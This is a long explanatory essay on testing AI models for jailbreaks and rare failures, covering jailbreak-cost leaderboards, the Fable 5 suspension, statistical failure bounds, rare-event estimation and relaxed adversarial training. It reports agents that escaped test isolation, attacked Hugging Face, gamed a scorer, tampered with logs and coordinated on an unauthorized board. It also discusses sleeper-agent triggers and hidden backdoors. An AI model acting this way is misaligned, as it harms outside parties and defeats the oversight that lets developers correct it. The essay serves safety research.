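| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The gap between Grok 4.5 and the two strongest models is at least 240-fold. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of breaking Grok for cyber requests alone at $24. More than three quarters of the attacks chosen by an expert were universal against Grok in at least one field, compared with about 6 per cent of the random ones, even though the expert had not tailored them to any particular model.

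Newer models weren't always safer. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3, and none of the ten was universal on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, though, Timm and colleagues found about as many universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. By contrast, neither the random search nor the expert's attacks produced a universal jailbreak on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models.

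The $14,000 figure is an estimated minimum, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone using this method would probably have to spend at least that much to find one, and the true cost might be far higher. The estimate depends on how many attacks the researchers tried. If one random attack in 200 had been universal, the chance of missing all of them in 1,000 tries would have been below 1 per cent. If only one in 10,000 had been, a search of that size would have found nothing about nine times in ten. The test can therefore rule out universal jailbreaks that are common in the collection, but it provides little evidence about rare ones.

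The floor also applies only to this kind of search, because Timm and colleagues left out the often more powerful methods that adapt an attack to the target's responses. This is how GPT-5.6 Sol could withstand FAR.AI's test shortly after AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round before its launch. OpenAI had dealt with AISI's specific attacks by then, so the two groups didn't test quite the same system. Even apart from that, AISI's few hours of expert work and FAR.AI's "more than $14,000" don't measure the same quantity. GPT-5.5 shows a similar contrast, since AISI had broken it in six hours.

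The estimate assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Someone who had to write it first would pay more, while someone who copied a working jailbreak from a friend would pay nothing. The researchers checked whether the models' answers were relevant and specific enough to act on, but not whether they were accurate. Automated graders decided what counted as success. In a sample that people also labelled, the graders missed 23.6 per cent of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the other replies, so the counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

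These limits hardly change the finding that the two weaker models were poorly protected. Random combinations of mostly public techniques jailbroke them for less than the price of a cheap phone, and Timm and colleagues say that defences already in use at other companies would have prevented this. As FAR.AI also says, the test is much better at exposing poor protection than at certifying good protection.

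### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 had been taken off the market a few weeks before FAR.AI's test because of a single reported jailbreak. Anthropic had released it on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

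On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government gave its reasons only in general terms. Bove's (2026) Fortune article, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the Trump administration cited national security and feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the official letter contained no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Most of the technical information about the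 episode therefore comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor.

According to Anthropic, the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

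Anthropic distinguishes three degrees of jailbreak severity. Its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed the Amazon finding as minor, like every other jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then. It also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model by 30 June, although its own staff, the US government, AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours looking before the launch.

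If that is right, Fable 5 was at that point an exception to AISI's finding of December 2025. But in its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that perfect resistance was probably impossible for any developer at present and that someone would likely find a universal jailbreak eventually. It rejected the idea that one narrow jailbreak should lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying this standard to every company would essentially stop the release of new frontier models.

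AISI's results support that argument, since no system it had tested by the end of 2025 would have met a standard of no jailbreaks at all. But the government may have had a more limited standard in mind, under which a weakness matters more when the model behind the safeguards is unusually dangerous. The Amazon researchers' results don't show that anyone could have reached Fable 5's most dangerous abilities by this route, and Anthropic's comparison with weaker models suggests that they hadn't come close. The case for the suspension depended on whether a more determined attacker could have got further, and the government did not publish its evidence.

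Anthropic responded by training a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the fix for what Anthropic regarded as a minor fault inconvenienced customers. The company says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

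The government let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Bove reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the two weeks as work to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, which is not what alignment researchers mean by the word. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to future models and began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale would rate a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain.

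### Existence and cost

The dispute over Fable 5 would have been clearer if both sides had separated whether a jailbreak exists from how much effort it takes to find one. A single success proves that a jailbreak exists, at least until the developer changes the system, but failed searches can't fully rule one out, as experts showed when they broke the two-stage classifier after the bounty. Capable teams have found jailbreaks in almost every deployed system they have examined closely. One would expect this from Christiano's 2018 argument, since most jailbreaks are benign failures, which he didn't think anyone could eliminate.

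The time needed to find a jailbreak has changed far more, rising from 10 minutes to seven hours. That is more than five doublings, whereas Redwood's adversarial training achieved one. The comparison is loose, because the companies added monitoring and other layers of defense as well as training. But it suggests that developers can make jailbreaks much slower to find, though without coming close to a guarantee against them, and that some developers have chosen not to do so.

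Making models harder to jailbreak helps against human attackers. Many will give up after an evening, and those who carry on may have to send thousands of suspicious requests, which gives the developer time to notice them and close their accounts. AISI adds that strong safeguards on the most capable systems delay the moment when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives governments and companies time to prepare. The delay is temporary, partly because developing a model with any given ability becomes cheaper every year.

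Attackers can also get around this protection by switching models or sharing jailbreaks. An attacker who can't spend 30 hours on Anthropic's classifiers may turn to a competitor's model that costs $58 to break. Only the first person to find a jailbreak has to do the full search. Anyone they share it with can use it with almost no effort until the developer notices and fixes the weakness, and nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

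## Rare harmful behaviour without an attacker

Christiano's argument was mainly about failures that, unlike jailbreaks, nobody goes looking for, and that appear only once people are relying on the system. A random test of practical size won't reveal a sufficiently rare failure, so researchers have developed ways to estimate how often such failures occur. In the worst incidents of 2026, however, AI agents often misbehaved on ordinary tasks.

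### What a clean test record rules out

Suppose a pharmacy chain tests a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The testers ask it 10,000 questions drawn at random from real customer questions, and every answer is safe. If each answer independently has a probability p of being dangerous, the chance that all 10,000 are safe is (1 − p)^10,000. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3 in 10,000, so this value of p is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. The test result is therefore compatible with up to about 300,000 dangerous answers if customers ask a billion questions.

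In general, n clean tests give an upper bound of about 3/n.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this permits in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The chatbot may never reach this bound, or give any dangerous answers at all, but 10,000 clean tests can't rule out that it will give 300,000.

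Showing that a model can be expected to fail no more than once in a billion uses takes about three billion tests without a failure. A person who checked one answer every ten seconds without a break would need about 950 years to check them all. An automated judge would be faster, but if it wrongly flagged one safe answer in a million, someone would have to review 3,000 false alarms.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, note that people query language models billions of times a day. Even a model that receives a million queries a day and gives a harmful answer to one in a million will average one harmful answer a day.

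*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) acknowledges that multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses gives only a first approximation, because the calculation assumes that uses are independent and conditions stay fixed. Failures may instead cluster. If the chatbot is wrong about one obscure drug, the error may do no harm for years, until a news story leads a hundred thousand people to ask about that drug on the same day.

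Like Hubinger's estimate from a clean training record, the bound applies only to questions from the same source as the test questions. Suppose none of the test questions mixed two languages, but one in a thousand future questions does, and the chatbot answers 1 per cent of those dangerously. A billion future questions would then produce 10,000 dangerous answers. Even three billion clean tests on single-language questions would not reveal this risk.

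### Looking where failures are likely

Testers need far fewer trials if they can guess which situations are dangerous, as in Jessica Taylor's proposal. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind tried this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) on two simulated agents, one that drove a car around a track and one that kept a human-like body standing.

The finished agents failed too rarely for a program to learn from their mistakes, but they had fallen and crashed much more often earlier in training. The researchers used records of those earlier failures to train a second network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track. Then they tested the finished agents on the starting conditions with the highest predicted chance of failure.

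With random testing, a typical humanoid agent failed once in 110,000 episodes. The predictor found a failure in about 33 episodes, a 3,100-fold improvement. The typical improvement for the car was 198-fold. Random testers would have needed more than 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's entire training used, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one humanoid failure.

A test made up of dangerous situations overstates how often the agent fails in ordinary use. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each trial by how common its situation is in use, divided by how common it is in the test. Suppose one car journey in a thousand is on ice, but testers put half of their journeys on ice. Ice is then 500 times as common in the test, so each crash on ice counts as 1/500 of a crash. If the car crashes on 5 of 1,000 test journeys, all of them icy, its estimated crash rate in ordinary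 use is 1 in 100,000 journeys. A thousand ordinary journeys would have included about one on ice, and probably no crash.

With this correction, Uesato and colleagues could reliably estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three from 15,000 episodes, whereas random testing needed about 510,000.

The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures. This is reasonable for failures like falling over, but much less so for malign ones, because an early version may not be capable of them. If an agent learns to deceive its testers only late in training, the early records will contain no examples of deception.

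### Estimating a failure without finding one

Importance sampling still requires finding some failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton, then at the Alignment Research Center, looked for an alternative. Christiano advised the project.

The researchers tested three small language models with one, two and four layers (a rough measure of how many steps of computation a model performs on its input). They generated random inputs by simple rules, such as fragments of computer code ending in a colon, and asked how often a model's top prediction for the next token would be a particular unlikely token. They measured the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, by running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to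 be useful.

Two of the methods searched for inputs that produced the token and applied importance sampling. A third, quadratic logit decomposition, instead ran the model on many ordinary inputs and recorded its internal state just before the output. It split each record into two statistically uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part to turn n records into n² artificial ones. It then counted how many of these would produce the token.

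A café could use similar reasoning. If it runs out of milk and bread on one day in a hundred each, it can estimate that it will run out of both on one day in 10,000, even if this has never happened. The estimate will be far too low if the same lorry delivers both. Quadratic logit decomposition also relies on the two parts being independent, and uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

The search methods gave the best estimates, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. A simple method that fitted a bell curve did only slightly better than a fixed guess. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true probability p with the penalty p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. This suits safety work, where underestimating a danger is usually the worse mistake.

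They remained interested in methods that don't search for failures, because some failures may be practically impossible to find. Their example is a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the scrambling as random. They also suggested training a model to lower its estimated probability of bad behaviour. With a search-based estimate, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training. Training with an estimate that doesn't depend on finding failures might reduce the ones that adversaries miss.

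The experiment is far from that goal. A developer could filter out a single forbidden token, but a serious failure would probably involve a long reply or a series of actions.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same three models and found that the search methods often failed on the rarest tokens. When these methods found no suitable input, they gave an estimate of zero, an especially dangerous mistake in a safety test. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu also objected that Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using the true probabilities, which a developer who needed an estimate would not know.

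Their own method divides a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event might be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of following the last. The method starts with a population of internal states, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. It was less biased than quadratic logit decomposition, although its errors varied more from token to token. It generally did better when the researchers penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better because its estimates tended to be too high. The choice between them therefore depends on how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm.

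### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Other researchers have worked with full-sized commercial models, but their methods rely on stronger assumptions. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt might get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of the harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. Testers can use it to see how close a prompt comes to causing a failure, even if none occurs.

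Most of the risk comes from the few prompts most likely to elicit a harmful answer, and a larger set of prompts will usually contain worse ones. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts gets a harmful answer once in 10^8 tries, and the worst of 1,000 once in 10^4. If the exponent halves again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst of 10,000 will get a harmful answer once in a hundred tries, and the worst of 100,000 once in ten. Testers who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

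Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, extrapolated roughly by fitting a power law to the ten worst test prompts. They assumed that −log Q(n) follows a power law in n, where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Their main test used prompts asking for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict the worst among as many as 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. For misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, the figure was 86 per cent.

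The researchers wrote those prompts to draw out harmful information, but they also ran a test in which nobody sought harm. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, such as a medical or sales assistant. They asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding being switched off, or copying itself elsewhere. Their predictions of the highest probability of choosing the bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 when no set of instructions in the test sample had raised that probability to 0.5. They acknowledge that a model's choice in a quiz may not reflect what it would do with real tools.

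The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, and the test prompts always came from the same source as the later ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that forecasts will tend to be too low if the test lacks a rare kind of input that appears in deployment, like the pharmacy questions in two languages. It proposes fine-tuning models to make their worst failures easier to forecast. During training, the researchers repeatedly divide the inputs at random into a small set and a large one, then measure how well the small set predicts the worst risk scores in the large one.

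Measuring low elicitation probabilities may also require testers to ask the same question thousands of times. Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by altering a model's internal state so that harmful answers became more common, then using importance sampling to correct for the alteration. Their estimates matched those from repeated sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. They could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

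They also showed that judging a model by a single answer to each request can be misleading. They put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open-weight models. When Olmo-3-7B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 0.3 per cent of the requests. When the researchers sampled its tokens at random and repeated each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 17.9 per cent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure rose from 1.6 to 74 per cent. Someone seeking harmful help could therefore have got it for many of these requests just by asking repeatedly. The same randomness affects everyone else, so a common input can also produce a rare failure.

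### Replaying real conversations

A company with many users can test a new model on what people said to the old one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers did this at OpenAI. They took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers compared these results with its behaviour in real conversations.

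Most of the predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate was unchanged from the previous model.

The least accurate prediction was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, which means getting a good score without properly doing the task. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. At that rate, a billion replies would contain about 350,000 cases, even if no user asked for one.

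Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real settings, such as in how software tools behaved; changes in what users said mattered less. With a perfect simulation, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. This is reassuring about shifts in ordinary conversation, at least from one release to the next.

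The main study is less reassuring about agents, because it excluded business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent and simulated only one reply at a time. It was also designed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred in at least 0.003 per cent of cases. A problem just below that threshold could occur almost 30,000 times in a billion replies. Replaying conversations can therefore measure fairly common faults, but it can't rule out a catastrophe that must not happen even once.

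### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but the tasks it assigned them did not include attacking Hugging Face.

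OpenAI asked Redwood and METR, another research organization, to investigate. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They examined events from 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI had chosen. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized board, and that 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

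Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes in his summary of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat throughout the test, called ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheating, and even tried to tamper with logs.

Accounts of the agents' motive changed over the summer. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's data. METR later concluded that they wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. On either account, the agents were trying to get a better score. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

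CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI found the behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

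The problem extended beyond OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has described agents escaping test environments to cheat. In separate tests with safeguards off, AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 4 to 15 per cent).

### Rare inputs or common failures

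The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit Christiano's picture of a system that does well on nearly every input and fails badly on a few. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that an unusual input triggered it. The agents were doing an assigned test, well over half of them joined in, and similar behaviour had been appearing for weeks. AISI's runs don't fit either, because a failure that occurs 8 per cent of the time will probably appear in a test of thirty runs.

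The number of agents involved exaggerates how common the initial failure was, because the agents were sharing what they learned. If each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovering a way to cheat, there is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one will discover it, and a message board can then spread it to the rest. Calculations that treat each use as independent leave out this spread. A failure that looks rare when testers examine agents one at a time can become common when the agents work together.

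A faulty objective explains more of the incident than a rare input does. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill at security tasks, but the agents pursued a high score, including by trying to deceive the scorer. It isn't clear how they came to do so, though one plausible guess is that training rewarded high scores however the agents got them. METR has called on companies to log such incidents and to investigate how the agents' motives arose from their training and deployment conditions.

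The attack reached the outside world because of errors in the test set-up. The isolation had weaknesses, and OpenAI had reduced the safeguards. OpenAI says in its technical report that its product safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe, but this is the company's own assessment, and detecting an attack does not necessarily prevent it. Better isolation would have contained the agents without changing what they were trying to do. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

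The attack is weak evidence for Christiano's claim that good average performance can hide rare catastrophes, because these agents' average performance was already poor. It is stronger evidence that malign failures are possible. Tampering with logs is hard to explain as a misunderstanding, and the agents applied considerable skill to a goal their developers hadn't intended. Such failures were common in this test, although Christiano had hoped they would be less likely than benign ones.

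None of these cases is a clear example of a well-behaved system doing something terrible in response to one strange input. The lack of a clear example is only modest evidence that such failures won't happen. If people used a model a hundred billion times without an irreversible disaster, the 3/n rule would put the rate below 3 in 100 billion for that model and those uses. That bound would not apply to the next model, which might have access to company servers or bank accounts.

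Common failures are easier to catch before release than rare ones. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The failure happened often enough to show up in ordinary testing, so OpenAI didn't need special methods for estimating rare events to find it.

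## Relaxations: testing a model on situations nobody can construct

Testers can't produce the inputs that cause some rare failures, even if they know exactly how the model works. Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that was set as a public challenge. Anyone who has the two primes can check them almost instantly by multiplying them, but finding them is so hard that nobody had published them by 2019.

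Suppose a bank's AI assistant works faithfully but will empty the accounts if its input ever contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a number nobody is known to have factored. An adversary could discover this rule inside the model and still be unable to trigger it, so the assistant would pass every round of adversarial training. Years later, someone might publish the factors, and the assistant would empty the accounts when it read them in the news.

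*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* extends the example to any condition that is easier to recognize than to produce. A model might wait for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Nobody knows whether a suitable input exists, so requiring the adversary to prove that its situation can occur would be a mistake.

Simpler triggers can also survive adversarial training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave badly when they saw a trigger, such as a statement that the year was 2024. They found that adversarial training could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely rather than to give up the bad behaviour.

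### Describing the situation instead

With a relaxation, the adversary only has to describe an input that it cannot construct. Christiano called the description a pseudo-input, and it stands for every input that fits it. One example is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048." Without anyone having to factor the number, the overseer works out what the model would do in that situation, and the developers penalize the model during training if that behavior would be bad.

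Christiano made two demands on any such method:

- It must still be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input.
- If the model behaves unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find one easily.

Every real failure fits some description, since even a word-for-word copy of the input counts as one. But a description helps only if the adversary can find it, so Christiano asked for more than coverage.

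A good model must be able to pass the test, so there are limits on what situations the adversary may describe. No model could behave acceptably in "a situation in which this model kills everyone", because the description already includes the failure. Christiano therefore wanted to allow descriptions like "an input that contains X" and exclude ones that build in the model's misbehaviour. Allowing a wider range of descriptions makes it easier to express real failures, but also makes it easier to wrongly fail a good model.

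A well-hidden trigger could defeat the adversary. Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, imagines developers hiding a secret shutdown phrase in a model's parameters so well that even the model would need astronomical time to find it. He cites a 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues arguing that this is provably possible for certain classes of models under known cryptographic assumptions, though he notes technical issues with the paper. A saboteur might hide a harmful trigger in the same way. The adversary could still suggest "an input that contains a secret phrase", but it would have no evidence that this model was more likely than any other to have such a trigger.

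### Hubinger's penalty, step by step

Hubinger turned the proposal into a penalty that developers could add to a model's ordinary training. The calculation has four steps:

1. **Set the standard.** The developers choose a standard of acceptable behaviour. Let C(M, x) be true if model M behaves unacceptably on input x.
2. **Propose a situation.** The adversary looks for a pseudo-input α on which M is particularly likely to behave unacceptably. α(x) is true if input x fits the description.
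3. **Estimate the risk.** The overseer estimates how likely it is that an input in deployment will fit α, and how likely M is to behave unacceptably if one does.
4. **Apply the penalty.** The training program multiplies the two probabilities and adjusts M to make the product smaller.

The penalty is therefore

L = P(α(x)) × P(C(M, x) | α(x)),

where x is an input from deployment and the vertical bar means "given that".

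Hubinger took two conditions for acceptability from Christiano. First, people can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. Second, requiring acceptable behaviour must not make a hard task much harder. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing interesting. It is acceptable for the bank's assistant to misread an invoice or decline to process it, but not to deceive the auditors.

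In the first version of the formula, the overseer only answered yes or no to whether the model was unacceptable on α. Hubinger preferred probabilities because they partly solve the problem of unfair descriptions. These invented figures show how:

| Model | Pseudo-input | Chance that it occurs | Chance of bad behaviour if it does | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the hidden rule | The input contains the factors of RSA-2048 | 20% | 99% | 0.198 |
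| Has no such rule | The input contains the factors of RSA-2048 | 20% | 0.1% | 0.0002 |
| Has no such rule | The input makes this model rob the bank | 0.0001% | 100% | 0.000001 |

Every model would fail on the last description under a yes-or-no rule. If the rule uses probabilities instead, the penalty for a good model is tiny because the overseer doesn't expect the situation to occur.

The product is the probability that an input fits the description and the model also behaves unacceptably. If the estimates are accurate, it can't exceed the total risk, but it can be much lower. If a model has three unrelated triggers, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a failure, a description of only one trigger gives a penalty of 0.01, while the total risk is nearly 0.03. Hubinger wrote that the penalty equals the total risk only if the description fits exactly the inputs on which the model fails.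 A commenter pointed out that the two are also equal if the description includes harmless inputs, as long as it includes all the failures.

The adversary could propose "an input on which M behaves unacceptably". The product would then equal the total risk, but the overseer would have to estimate it without the adversary's help. Hubinger saw two reasons to keep a separate adversary. Developers could make it present its case in a form that the overseer can check easily, and they could train it by rewarding descriptions that raise the overseer's estimate.

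It is also technically difficult to assign probabilities to statements that mathematics already makes true or false, such as whether a particular proof exists. Hubinger suggested instead asking the overseer for the fair price of a contract that pays $1 if the description fits and the model misbehaves, with a full refund if the description doesn't fit. A price of 99 cents would correspond to a 99 per cent chance of misbehaviour given the description.

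### What the overseer would have to know

Neither the overseer nor the adversary can try the model on the factors of RSA-2048, so the overseer has to predict what the model would do from what it knows about the model. Hubinger thought this might be manageable, because a condition the model has no information about and can't test shouldn't affect its behaviour. The overseer would then only have to consider conditions that could affect what the model does.

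In Hubinger's proposal, the overseer is an amplified version of the model, such as a person who can consult copies of it, so it should know about any condition that the model knows about. But an overseer made from an untrustworthy model may also be untrustworthy, which Hubinger called the recursion problem. He suggested using an older version that the developers already trust and checking the new model before it has had time to learn how to deceive the old one. If a check finds a problem, the overseer can locate where it began by repeatedly halving the range of saved versions to search, which takes about ten checks for 1,000 versions. The developers then restart training from just before that point.

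The overseer's estimates also have to be reliable. If it puts the chance of unacceptable behaviour below one in a million, the true chance must be that low. Hubinger wanted the overseer to be very uncertain by default, so that a dangerous model couldn't pass just by being confusing. It would become confident in a model only after understanding the model well enough to know that it would have noticed a problem.

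A safe but opaque model would also fail. The bank's assistant might have no hidden rule and still get a high penalty because nobody could confirm that. Hubinger's approach therefore needed a model that was acceptable, competitive with other models and transparent enough for people to confirm that it was acceptable. He considered the existence of such a model the approach's most critical condition. It is a harder version of Christiano's demand that a good model be able to pass.

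One commenter objected that the penalty could also make bad behaviour harder to detect, because training a model to satisfy the overseer might teach it to look acceptable. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns. He hoped to use the penalty before the model became deceptive, when developers would face only the more familiar problem of a model fitting its training signal too closely. He suggested enforcing an easily checked property that rules out deception, such as myopia, which roughly means that the model doesn't pursue long-term goals.

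### Borrowing from formal verification

Relaxation is a standard technique in formal verification. Suppose engineers want to prove that a neural network never makes an insulin pump deliver more than five units at once. They can't run the network on every possible combination of sensor readings, so they calculate a range certain to contain every output. If the top of the range is 4.2 units, the proof is complete.

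The range may be too wide. A common component of neural networks, called a ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Take the function

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1.

The difference is always zero, since both terms are the same. But interval arithmetic, a simple way to calculate such a range, treats the terms separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so the calculated range runs from 0 − 1 to 1 − 0, or [−1, 1]. An adversary working within this relaxation can produce an output of 1 by setting the first term to 1 and the second to 0, even though no value of x does both.

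A range calculated in this way includes every real failure, but it can also include failures that the network would never produce. A perfectly safe network may therefore not pass, so the method doesn't guarantee that Christiano's other demand is met.

Engineers can narrow the range by dividing up the inputs. If they cut the interval from 0 to 1 into 100 equal parts, the same calculation puts f(x) between −0.01 and 0.01 on each part. But cutting each input of a ten-input network into 100 parts gives 10^20 combinations to check. Engineers can also use a method that tracks where each quantity came from, which would show that the two terms cancel.

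Christiano saw two main difficulties in applying verification to powerful models. One was complexity, since proving things about a model that does interesting computation is extremely hard. He thought this might be manageable if developers trained the model to be easier to verify and checked only an easy property that it satisfied by a wide margin. In the pump example, a network that never came close to five units would pass even if the calculated range were somewhat too wide.

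Shah also raised the other difficulty, specification. "Never deceive the auditors" is harder to write as a formula than "never more than five units." Christiano wrote that at first sight this looked more like an unfixable deal-breaker. Besides the slow model of the overseer that he discussed with Shah, he considered building trust in stages. Developers would start with a weak model or a narrow range of questions, for which a guarantee is more feasible, and use each trusted model to verify the next.

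Pseudo-inputs came from a third idea, borrowing the relaxation without writing a full specification. An exact proof that no input causes a catastrophe could consist of checking the model on every possible input, but a language model has far too many inputs for that. Giving the adversary more freedom can make the proof much shorter, as when one line of interval arithmetic covers every x between −1 and 1. Christiano proposed giving similar freedom to an adversary that searches for catastrophes, and having an overseer rather than a formula judge whether it has found one.

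### Training against altered internal states

Christiano also suggested letting the adversary change some of the model's internal computation. In an online discussion of the RSA-2048 example, one commenter explained why this might work. If part of the model computes "if RSA-2048 has been factored, misbehave", a small change could turn it into "misbehave". The adversary could then expose the rule without finding the factors.

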